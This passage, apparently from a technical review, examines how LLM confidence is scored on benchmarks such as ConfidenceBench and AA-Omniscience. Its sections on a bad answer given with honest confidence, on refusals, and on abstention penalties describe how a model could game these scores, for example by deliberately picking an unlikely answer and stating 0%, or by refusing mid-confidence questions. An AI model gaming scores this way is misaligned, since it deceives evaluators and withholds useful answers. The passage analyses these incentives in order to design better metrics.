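| Tester | Score from always stating own accuracy | Actual score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.143 | 0.103 | 0.040 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.182 | 0.103 | 0.079 |
| Human tester | 0.208 | 0.105 | 0.103 |

The improvement is resolution minus reliability. It equals 28% of Gemini's uncertainty term, 44% of Opus's and about half of the human's. The three scores are almost equal, but Gemini's comes much more from answering correctly, while the human's comes more from knowing which answers were right.

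The 0.1875 baseline is also harder to beat than it looks. A model with Opus 4.1's accuracy of 67.3% that always stated 67.3% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.220, worse than the random guesser. Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, so its confidences were informative. Flash-Lite's 0.367 is a real failure, because it would have scored 0.247 by always stating its own accuracy.

Some of the improvement may come from recognising the type of question. The researchers give the human's accuracy as 92% on spatial questions, 88% on mathematics, 56% on word lookup and 28% on unknowable questions. Stating the accuracy for each question's type would score 0.157, against 0.224 for always stating the 66% average. The results table gives 70.5% instead of 66%, a difference of nine questions that the researchers don't explain.

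Resolution can differ between sources of confidence with similar ECEs. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found ECEs of 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for agreement among samples, but agreement had more than twice the resolution. The ECEs came from partly different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough. Resolution is also the part of the score that relabelling the confidences can't improve, as Zhu and Ebert note in their guidance on weather forecasts.

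A harness that reports the three parts needs to show resolution and reliability error together, because resolution ignores direction. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes, a model that gave 0% to every right answer and 100% to every wrong one would have the highest possible resolution. Its reliability error would be 1. The parts also don't add up exactly to the full score when a bin mixes different confidences. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, ten bins left a discrepancy of 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence, which is larger than the gap between ConfidenceBench's top three. Siegert's method of subtracting whole scores avoids this discrepancy.

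### An honest confidence in a bad answer

The Brier score is proper, so for any given answer, a model gets its best expected score by stating its true confidence. This doesn't guarantee that the answer most likely to be right will get the best expected score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, its expected score is p(1 − p), by the formula in the earlier proof.

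Suppose a model assigns one option a 60% chance of being correct and another a 5% chance. If it chooses the first and states 60%, its expected squared error is 0.24. If it chooses the second and states 5%, its expected squared error is 0.0475, about five times better, even though that answer is almost certainly wrong by the model's own estimate.

With four options, choosing the least likely one always gives a better expected score than choosing the most likely one, unless the model is certain of the answer or considers all four equally likely. A model that could rule out one option on every question could choose it each time, state 0%, and get a perfect Brier score without answering any question correctly.

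The 15 models show no sign of doing this. Their accuracies range from 55% to 83%, and the prompt doesn't include the scoring rule. The danger arises when a developer trains a model on the score or describes the scoring in the prompt. Publishing accuracy beside the Brier score would reveal the behavior but wouldn't remove the incentive for it.

One remedy is to have the model state a probability for every option and to take the option with the highest probability as its answer. The Brier score, in the form that *Whom to Query for What* (2026) uses, then sums the squared errors over all options:

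Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ꜀ (pᵢ꜀ − yᵢ꜀)²

Here yᵢ꜀ is 1 if option c is correct for question i, and 0 otherwise. If a model assigns four options probabilities of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% and reports them accurately, its expected score under those probabilities is 0.575. If it swaps the 60% and the 5% in its report to "choose" the least likely option, its expected score rises to 1.18. These scores run from 0 to 2, and equal probabilities on all four options score 0.75, so they aren't comparable with ConfidenceBench's scores.

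Asking for a distribution can also improve the confidences. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared it with asking for a single confidence on three sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1's Brier score fell from 0.263 to 0.163 and its AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.760, while its accuracy hardly changed. Open questions are harder because nobody can list every possible answer, so the researchers added "None of the above" to absorb the remaining probability. A harness also needs a rule for when the numbers don't sum to 1. When Wang and colleagues rescaled the numbers themselves instead of asking GPT-4.1 to make them sum to 1, its ECE on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.136 to 0.109.

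The other remedy is to reward correctness as well as confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models with the reward

R = y − (c − y)²

where y is the correctness label and c is the stated confidence. With an honest confidence the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which always increases with p. The 60% option now earns 0.36 and the 5% option 0.0025. The proof needs a scoring rule with a bounded penalty. If the log score replaced the Brier term, the 60% option would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, while an answer known to be wrong, with 0% confidence, would earn 0.

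In their experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, training with this reward gave an ECE of 0.03 on a set of multi-step questions, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was 62.1% with this reward and 63.0% with correctness alone, so the model evidently didn't learn to give wrong answers on purpose.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, still see a weakness in this score, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 if the model states 0% confidence. On very hard questions the expected score, p², also rises slowly, so raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 5% gains almost nothing. Their own reward gives a right answer 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²) and a wrong one −β₂c², so every right answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. But the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of β₁p /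 (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)). This equals p for every p only if β₁ = β₂, so any other setting encourages the model to misstate its confidence.

Adding correctness to the score works better for training than for a leaderboard. Accuracy minus Brier score would be 0.724 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.657 for Opus 4.6 and 0.600 for the human, the reverse of their ranking by improvement over a constant confidence. For multiple-choice tests, scoring the full probability distribution over the answer options is the cleaner solution.

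### Refusals and unreadable replies

ConfidenceBench treats any reply without a valid letter as a refusal, and its stated rule is to score refusals as random answers with 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues argue that leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse the hardest questions. They are right, but under their rule a model could still improve its expected score by refusing every question it has between a 25% and 75% chance of getting right. A refusal has an expected squared error of 0.1875, and answering those questions with honestly stated confidence gives a higher expected error.

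The rule also treats every refusal as a sign of ignorance. Most refusals were on word-lookup questions, and most of those were because the model would not reproduce text from a copyrighted book. Refusals for that reason are not evidence of how confident the model was.

The published results don't seem to follow the rule. If all 600 replies counted, each accuracy would be a multiple of 1/600, rounded to three decimals. This holds for the eight models with no refusals but fails for five of the other seven, such as GPT-5 Low at 0.749. The table probably covers only the replies with a valid answer. If so, its scores have the bias that the rule was meant to prevent.

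GPT-5 Nano refused most often, in 112 of 600 replies. If 0.133 is its score on the other 488, the treatment of refusals alone could more than double it:

| Treatment of a refusal | Nano's Brier score |
|---|---|
| Wrong, with 0% confidence | 0.108 |
| Left out | 0.133 |
| Random answer, with 25% confidence | 0.143 |
| Wrong, with 100% confidence | 0.295 |

The default in HLE's judge would produce the bottom row. Evaluations commonly leave out replies, sometimes many of them. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) dropped 17% of responses on average because the software couldn't extract an answer or a confidence. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals and unreadable replies as wrong so that every model has the same denominator. That is reasonable for accuracy, but it doesn't supply a confidence to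 score.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) excludes technical failures, counts abstentions in a measure of restraint, and calculates calibration only from the answers a model gives without qualification. *RefusalBench* (2025) asks for a confidence even when the model refuses, and computes ECE separately for answers and refusals. The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) lets the model say "I don't know" but then asks for its best guess and a confidence in that guess. The *I-CALM* approach suits a shared harness best, because it records the choice to abstain and still produces a number to score. It won't help with copyright refusals or broken replies, which a harness should count and publish separately.

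### How far the ranking can be trusted

ConfidenceBench's error bars show how much a model's score varied between its three runs. Opus 4.5 got the same number of questions right each time, so the standard deviation of its accuracy is 0. But every run used the same 200 questions, and a different 200 could have given quite different results. Li and colleagues resampled 1,502 questions and report an interval of about ±0.010 around a Brier score. If scores varied equally from question to question, 200 questions would give about ±0.027. Comparing models question by question would narrow this interval somewhat, but the order of the top three is not meaningful, nor are most of the gaps between neighbours in the table. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Flash-Lite is too large to be due to chance.

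The human result comes from one volunteer in one session. The volunteer could search the internet, which should help a lot with word lookup, but the one-minute limit would hurt on long calculations. Two models "achieve lower Brier scores than the human tester", but this doesn't show that models match people in general.

On the unknowable questions, the stronger models stated about 25% confidence, as the prompt tells a model to do when guessing, but were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence and consider it preferable to overconfidence. A likelier explanation is that the questions are flawed because some options were easier to guess than others. Someone who has never seen the kiosk may still know which colours are common for kiosks in Madrid. The human got 28% right, which is about chance.

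On the unknowable questions, a model that states 25% confidence scores worse the more often it guesses right. Each right answer adds 0.5625 to the Brier sum, and each wrong one adds 0.0625. A model that was right half the time would average 0.3125, worse than the 0.1875 expected from a model that guessed at random. An unknowable question therefore works as intended only if the four options look equally likely to someone who knows everything except the fact in question.

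Outsiders can't check for such cues, because the questions are private. The first author wrote all of them without help from a language model, and the team checked the answers by computation or against primary sources. Privacy keeps the questions out of public training data, although the model companies received every question through their APIs. It also prevents outsiders from looking for wrong reference answers, which readers of HLE found in large numbers once its questions were public. Outsiders could still do much of the checking without the questions if the researchers published each reply's category, chosen letter, correct letter and confidence. Anyone could then recompute the scores, separate reliability from resolution, determine how the table treats refusals, and see how far above chance the models were on the unknowable questions.

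## AA-Omniscience: scoring the choice to answer or abstain

HLE and ConfidenceBench ask a model to state its confidence as a number. A harness can instead deduct points for wrong answers and let the model decline to answer, so that an unsure model does better by declining. This tests a simple form of control as well as monitoring. But because the model doesn't report its confidence, the harness can't distinguish an answer the model was 55% sure of from one it was 99% sure of.

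Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and publishes the results, built AA-Omniscience on this principle. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from sources such as official documentation, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. The team used leading models' results to keep the set difficult. Every question has a short, exact answer, and models have to answer from memory, without search or other tools. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording may favour models of the same family.

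### Four grades and two formulas

A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty about the value counts as not attempted. A reply of "I don't know" followed by two possible names also counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is right.

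Write c for the number of correct answers, m for partially correct, i for incorrect and a for abstentions. Then

Index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + m + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (m + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model didn't get right. If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the two formulas combine into

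Index = 100 · [A − H(1 − A)]

so any two of the three published numbers give the third.

A partially correct answer scores 0, the same as an abstention, so grading an answer "incorrect" instead of "partially correct" lowers its score by a full point. The grading prompt doesn't separate the two very consistently. It classes "1.5" as incorrect when the reference is software version 1.5.0, although the answer is correct but incomplete. It classes 100.2 million as correct when the reference is 100 million, but 28.1 million as only partially correct when the reference is 28 million.

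### When answering pays

Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right, and ignore partial credit. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive only if p is above 50%, so a model that wants the best score should answer when it is more than 50% sure and decline otherwise. If the penalty for a wrong answer is k points instead of 1, the expected score is p − k(1 − p), and answering pays when

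p > k / (1 + k)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so models trained to do well on them learn to guess. They propose choosing a threshold t, telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Substituting k = t/(1 − t) into the condition above gives p > t.

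With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and with t = 0.9 it is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points with the first penalty, so it should answer. With the second, its expected score is 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1 point, so it should abstain.

The penalty is therefore a judgement about how much harm a wrong answer does. Jackson and colleagues write that their index aligns scores with a model's expected usefulness, but this is true only when a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right one does good. That assumption may be reasonable for general research questions, but for a drug dose, a penalty of 9 is probably too low.

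### A prompt that leaves out the penalty

The AA-Omniscience prompt instructs models to be clear if they don't know an answer or need more context. It states that this is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. The model therefore has to guess how confident it should be before answering, and a wrong guess lowers its score for reasons unrelated to what it knows or how well it monitors its knowledge.

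The table shows how a hypothetical, perfectly calibrated model scores on 1,000 questions using four ways of deciding when to answer, under each of three penalties. The model's confidence in its answer is 90% on 300 questions, 60% on another 300, and 20% on the remaining 400.

| Policy | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
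| Answer everything | 53% | 100% | 6 | −88 | −370 |
| Answer above 50% | 45% | 27% | 30 | 0 | −90 |
| Answer above 75% | 27% | 4% | 24 | 18 | 0 |
| Decline everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model knows the same things in every row, and its confidence is equally good. The prompt discourages it from answering every question but gives it no reason to prefer a cut-off of 50% to one of 75%. On AA-Omniscience, which uses a penalty of 1, the more cautious cut-off would lower its score by 6 points. A developer who has read the published scoring rule could train a model to use the 50% cut-off, while a developer who made a model more cautious for its users' benefit would lose points.

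Stating the penalty may not be enough to make a model adjust how often it abstains. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on mathematics problems with Kalai and colleagues' instruction in the prompt. They drew a new t at random for each problem and used the matching penalty as the reward. The trained model refused more often, but its refusal rate barely changed with t. It declined too many questions even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. This was a preliminary experiment on one small model, so it is weak evidence about how leading models would respond to a stated penalty.

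Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence with each answer, and afterwards counted any answer with a confidence below the threshold t as an abstention. This suits a shared harness better, because a single run gives the score for every threshold. However, it tests only the confidence a model reports and no longer tests whether the model itself declines to answer.

### What the hallucination rate hides

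Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models, and only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above 0 on the index. The table below shows two of these three models and two others. The last column is the share of right answers among those graded right or wrong. It is calculated from the rounded accuracy and hallucination rate, as is the index for every model except Opus.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Index | Right when it answers (%) |
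|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 48 | 4.8 | 54 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | about 0 | 50 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 81 | about −10 | 44 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | about −6 | 42 |

Haiku's hallucination rate was 26%, less than a third of GPT-5's, but the two models were right about equally often when they answered. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers because it answered fewer questions. About 58% of the answers it did give were wrong, so its hallucination rate is not the chance that a given answer is wrong.

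The opposite mistake is possible with a very knowledgeable model. If a model answers every question and gets 95% right, its hallucination rate is 100%, because the rate covers only the questions it didn't get right, and it answered all of those incorrectly instead of abstaining.

A model can get a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest rate of any model, 1%, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the results page for version 1.0, as of September 2026. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported an index of −1 for the model, the highest in its size class. Together, these figures imply that it answered no more than about 1% of the questions correctly, assuming that a change of grader in between made little difference. Artificial Analysis credited it with "an honest posture", which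 is fair because declining is better than inventing an answer. But the low rate is not evidence of self-knowledge, because a program that always printed "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 0.

Jackson and colleagues recognise this problem with the index. A model that always abstained would have placed fourth among their 36 models, though in practice every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answers everything with 50% accuracy would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that always abstains would still score 0. But the change would also lower the threshold for answering from 50% to 33%, so it would reward some answers that are more likely wrong than right. Publishing the share of questions attempted would identify models that score well by abstaining,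 without encouraging guesses.

Even that share doesn't show whether a model declined the right questions. MiniCPM5-2B, a larger model in the same series, attempted 29% of the questions, according to a September post by Artificial Analysis (2026). It got 8% of all questions right and scored −12. Only about 28% of its attempts were right, so it answered many questions that it should have declined under a 50% threshold. We can't tell whether it knew more about the questions it attempted than about those it declined, because it gave no answers to the latter.

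Wu and colleagues define good abstention by two conditions. A model should be right on more than a share t of the questions it answers, and fewer than a share t of the questions it declines should be ones it could have answered correctly. Checking the second condition requires the model's best guess on every question it declines. The *I-CALM* prompt already includes this request, but a harness could move it to a follow-up turn so that it doesn't affect the decision to abstain.

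### Points for degrees of confidence

RadLE 2.0, a radiology benchmark, uses confidence levels from 0 to 4, a scale finer than a yes-or-no decision but coarser than a percentage. Whether such a scale encourages honest reports depends on the points assigned to each level.

The simplest rule for five levels would add c points for a right answer at level c and deduct c points for a wrong one. It looks fair because bold claims carry more risk. The expected score is

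pc − (1 − p)c = c(2p − 1)

For any p above 50%, the expected score grows with c, so the best report is 4. Below 50%, the best report is 0. A radiologist who was 55% sure of a diagnosis and one who was 99% sure would both do best to claim maximum confidence. The rule is therefore not proper, and an optimal test-taker would use only two of the five levels. With only those two levels in use, the rule is the same as AA-Omniscience's with every score multiplied by four.

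Wu and colleagues' work provides a way to choose better points. They rescale Kalai and colleagues' scoring so that, for each threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 2t − 1, which leaves the best decision unchanged. A model that states confidence s answers at every threshold up to s and abstains at every threshold above it. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

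s(2y − 1) + ∫ₛ¹ (2t − 1) dt = 2sy − s²

This equals y − (s − y)², the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train models to be both correct and calibrated, so abstention scoring and the Brier score are closely related. This score averages over all thresholds, whereas AA-Omniscience tests a model's decision at one.

For a scale from 0 to 4, setting s = c/4 and multiplying by 16 gives whole numbers:

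| Level | Right answer | Wrong answer | Best report if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | below 12.5% |
| 1 | +7 | −1 | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| 2 | +12 | −4 | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| 3 | +15 | −9 | 62.5% to 87.5% |
| 4 | +16 | −16 | above 87.5% |

Going from level 3 to level 4 adds only 1 point for a right answer but subtracts 7 more for a wrong one, so a model should choose the top level only when it is nearly sure. Each of the five levels is now the best choice for some range of probabilities. The prompt would still need to include the points or the ranges, for the same reason that AA-Omniscience's prompt should include its penalty.

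### Changes of grader, questions and weights

AA-Omniscience has changed several times since Artificial Analysis launched it on 16 November 2025. The announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), described it as a complement to the company's Intelligence Index, an average of many benchmarks that the company uses to rank models. The benchmark became part of that index in January 2026, according to the company's version history.

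The first grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had agreed best with human graders. When Google withdrew it, Artificial Analysis switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and in August 2026 to GPT-5.6 Luna. After the August change, Artificial Analysis (2026) stated that all its published results now reflected the new version. A new grader can mark stored replies again, so old models don't have to produce new answers. The company also reported that most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index, but AA-Omniscience then made up only 12% of the index, so a model's AA-Omniscience results could still have changed by several points.

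In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the benchmark, which cut the question set from 6,000 to 3,000. It removed the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. It also renamed the index the "Net Score" and warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Artificial Analysis evidently ran many older models on the new questions. Its current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, includes a chart of each model's change from version 1.0 to 1.1 and a comparison of public and private questions that covered 86 models at launch. Coverage of the older models may be incomplete. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of models with their scores, enters "N/A" for any model without a published total on the new Intelligence Index, even if it had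 one on the old. However, a total could also be missing because of another benchmark added to the index at the same time.

Most models scored lower on version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the removal of easy questions. But Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort rose from 43 to 46, so subtracting a fixed number of points from version 1.0 scores wouldn't convert them to version 1.1, and a model without results on the new questions can't be placed accurately in the new table.

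Artificial Analysis has also changed how its Intelligence Index uses the results. In June 2026 it began to count accuracy and the non-hallucination rate (1 − H) as separate components, with weights of 8% and 4%, and in September it raised the weights to 10% and 5%. The split changes the incentive to abstain. A model that declines every question now earns 5 points from the two components combined, the same as a model that answers every question and gets half of them right.

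The best threshold also depends on the model. Answering one more question with probability p of being right adds to accuracy, but it changes the hallucination rate as well. The answer raises the combined score only if

2p(1 − A) > (1 − p) + Hp

or, rearranged,

p > 1 / (3 − 2A − H)

A model that has declined every question so far gains by answering if it is more than 33% sure. For a model with 60% accuracy and a 20% hallucination rate, the threshold is 62.5%. Under the Net Score, the threshold is 50% for both models. A developer can't optimise for both published figures at once, and the prompt doesn't include the threshold for either.

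### The latest scores

As of 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest Net Score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%. Argon is not in the top three by Net Score, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly.

The best index on version 1.0 rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 44 in September 2026. Changes of grader make the comparison inexact, but they are unlikely to explain much of a gain this large.

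Small differences in the current table are less certain. Artificial Analysis runs each model once. Jackson and colleagues justified this for version 1.0 by repeating the test ten times on some models and finding a standard deviation below 0.005. The scale is presumably −1 to 1, so 0.005 equals half a point. Like ConfidenceBench's error bars, this figure leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. With 3,000 questions, that uncertainty is roughly 2 points either way for a leading model's score, so the order of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could easily be due to chance.

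Carbon's lead over Fable 5.1 is too large for that, but it depends on the penalty. The published figures imply that Carbon answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, while Fable 5.1 answers 68% correctly and 22% incorrectly. If the penalty for a wrong answer were half a point, as Jackson and colleagues suggest for a later version, Carbon would score about 56 and Fable 5.1 about 57. If it were 3 points, which makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. These recalculations assume that each model would answer the same questions whatever the penalty, which is likely as long as the prompt doesn't mention one.

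## An experiment on the confidence scale: 0 to 20 against 0 to 100

A harness that asks a model to state its confidence has to specify a scale. HLE and ConfidenceBench both use 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether the choice of scale affects the results. They gave six models about 3,100 questions, which included multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge) and mathematics problems from GSM8K. The prompt asked for an answer and then a whole number between a lower limit, defined as "no confidence at all", and an upper limit, defined as "absolute certainty".

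In the main experiments, only the limits changed. The researchers varied the fineness of the scale (0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100), raised the lower limit to 20, 40 or 60 while keeping the top at 100, and tried irregular ranges such as 0 to 73. To compare scales, they converted each reply c to a number between 0 and 1, where l and u are the limits:

confidence = (c − l) / (u − l)

A reply of 19 on the 0–20 scale and a reply of 95 on the 0–100 scale both become 0.95.

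### Most replies use three numbers

On the 0 to 100 scale, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and three numbers made up most of its replies.

| Model | Most common reply | Share of replies (%) | Share of top three (%) | Right when it gives the most common reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42 | 85 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68 | 92 | 79 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 90 | 36 | 78 | 79 |
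| Llama-4-Scout | 90 | 39 | 82 | 76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51 | 89 | 83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56 | 90 | 71 |

The preference for round numbers persisted on irregular scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five made up 71% to 83% of the replies, although they are only about 20% of the whole numbers in that range. On a scale from 3 to 38, they made up 58% to 68%, and 9% to 21% of replies were well outside the permitted range. A harness with an unusual scale would therefore need a rule for handling out-of-range replies. Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often round numbers occur in training text.

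### What clustering does to binned scores

When a model states the same confidence on most questions, its ECE mostly measures the gap between that confidence and its accuracy on those questions. Gemini stated 100% on 68.4% of the questions and was wrong on 21% of those, which gives 0.684 × 0.21 = 0.144, close to its published ECE of 0.15.

The ECE also depends on whether two common confidence values fall in the same bin. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 100 answers, of which 95 are right, and 100% confidence to another 100, of which 85 are right. In separate bins, the gaps are 5 and 15 points, so the ECE is 0.10. In one bin, the average confidence is 95% and the accuracy is 90%, so the ECE is 0.05, because the underconfidence at 90% cancels some of the overconfidence at 100%.

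For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the same replies gave an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. Another problem with bins that hold equal numbers of answers, which HLE also uses, is that the grouping can depend on how the software orders ties. If 42% of the replies give a confidence of 95, several bin boundaries fall among identical values.

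A harness can avoid both problems by making one group for each number a model states. This is practical with fewer than 30 numbers in use, although rarely used numbers will still show gaps by chance. The Brier score and AUROC don't need bins.

### The results for 0 to 20 and 60 to 100

Dai and Wang compared the scales by M-ratio, which is metacognitive sensitivity divided by task sensitivity. They added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only for the comparison of scale granularity.

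| Model | M-ratio, 0–100 | M-ratio, 0–20 | M-ratio, 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.79 | not tested |

Every model did best on the 0–20 scale. The average M-ratio was 0.70 on the 0–5 scale, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. ECE was also lowest on 0–20 for all six main models, by 0.02 to 0.04 compared with 0–100.

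A 0–20 scale loses very little precision. Its 21 values correspond to the multiples of five from 0 to 100, and 89% to 97% of the replies on the 0–100 scale were already multiples of five. Rounding a probability to the nearest 5% changes it by at most 0.025, which, by the earlier proof, adds at most 0.025² ≈ 0.0006 to the expected Brier score.

The gain is also small. If the confidences for right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, the published changes in meta-d′ would correspond to an AUROC increase of at most about 0.02. Raising the lower limit to 60 would correspond to a fall of 0.06 to 0.09.

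Dai and Wang attribute the fall to the models' failure to spread their replies over the new range. On the 60–100 scale, the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's replies covered only 3.1% of the range, or just over one point. But the scoring method could also have contributed. To calculate meta-d′, the researchers converted each reply to a 0–1 scale and counted it as high confidence if it was above a fixed cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95. A reply of 95 is above the 0.9 cut-off on the 0–100 scale, but on the 60–100 scale it becomes (95 − 60)/40 = 0.875 and counts as low. A model that gave the same replies on both scales could therefore get different scores. AUROC would not have this problem, because the conversion preserves the order of the replies, but the paper reports AUROC only for the 0–100 scale.

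### A task sensitivity calculated from confidence

The M-ratio is supposed to correct for how well a model does the task, so its denominator, d′, has to come from the model's answers to the task, as in Servajean and Servajean's experiments.

Dai and Wang instead define d′ from confidence. Their formulas for d′ and meta-d′ have the same form:

z(share of right answers with confidence above a cut-off) − z(share of wrong answers with confidence above it)

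The only difference is the cut-off, which for d′ is the model's "own Type-1 decision criterion". The paper doesn't specify this criterion, and a model that picks one of four options or works out a number has no obvious one. If the two cut-offs were equal, the M-ratio would always be 1. Cacioli abandoned a similar calculation because it forces the ratio towards 1.

The published ratios are mostly well below 1, so the cut-offs must differ or the researchers calculated d′ differently. Dividing each meta-d′ by its M-ratio gives the d′ they used, which is between about 1.8 and 2.0 for every model on the scales in the table. But the main models' accuracies ranged from 68% to 81%, which would correspond to d′ values of about 0.9 to 1.8 in a two-choice task with no bias towards either answer. The denominator therefore doesn't reflect task performance, and the M-ratio is roughly meta-d′ divided by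 a constant.

Small changes in this denominator, d′, can still affect the M-ratio. Llama-4-Scout's M-ratio rose by 9% on the 0–20 scale, from 0.76 to 0.83, but its meta-d′ rose by only 2%, from 1.52 to 1.55. Most of the apparent gain came from a lower d′, although the model's accuracy hardly changed.

These M-ratios can't show that GPT-5.2 monitors itself more efficiently than Qwen3-30B after allowing for its higher accuracy. Comparing scales within one model is safer, because each main model's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between scales of different fineness. With so little difference to correct for, meta-d′ alone would show whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on one scale than on another at the chosen cut-off.

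### Published figures that don't fit together

Even that weaker reading depends on the data, and some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers to which it gave 100, and on 78% of all its answers. It therefore gave 100 to about 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. A right answer can tie with a wrong answer at 100 but can't rank above it. Even if Gemini's confidence perfectly separated all its other answers, its AUROC could be at most

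0.35 + ½ × 0.69 × 0.65 = 0.57

The paper reports an AUROC of 0.79, but using its separate figures for each dataset raises the average limit only to about 0.62. Qwen3-30B, the other model whose most common reply was 100, also has a published AUROC above its limit.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini also had surprisingly low accuracy on GSM8K, at 78% and 75%, while the older OpenAI models that Han and colleagues tested all got over 96%. The most likely explanation is that the software failed to extract many correct answers or marked them wrong. This would have made the models look more overconfident than they were, so Gemini's 79% at full confidence may be too low. The results are also unusually regular. For all six models, accuracy at the most common reply was exactly 4 points lower on GSM8K than on MMLU, and another 4 points lower on TruthfulQA. The gain from the 0–20 scale was the same at all three temperatures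 tested, 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for Llama-4-Maverick, although newly sampled replies would normally produce some variation.

The raw replies could settle these questions, but the public materials that the paper lists don't include them. The clustering is still credible, because counting replies doesn't require marking the answers, and Steyvers and colleagues found a similarly narrow set of values in two other models. The advantage of the 0–20 scale needs an independent test before a harness adopts the scale for that reason.

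### Whether the labels ask for a probability

A calibration score treats a stated 0 as a 0% chance of being right. But a model that guesses among four options has a 25% chance, and "no confidence at all" is a natural description of a guess. Suppose a model uses 0 for a pure guess, 100 for certainty, and scales the numbers between them evenly. A reply of 50 would then mean a 62.5% chance of being right. Even if that estimate were accurate, the model would look 12.5 points underconfident. In GSM8K, where the answer could be any number, a guess is almost never right, so a reply of 0 would mean a probability near zero.

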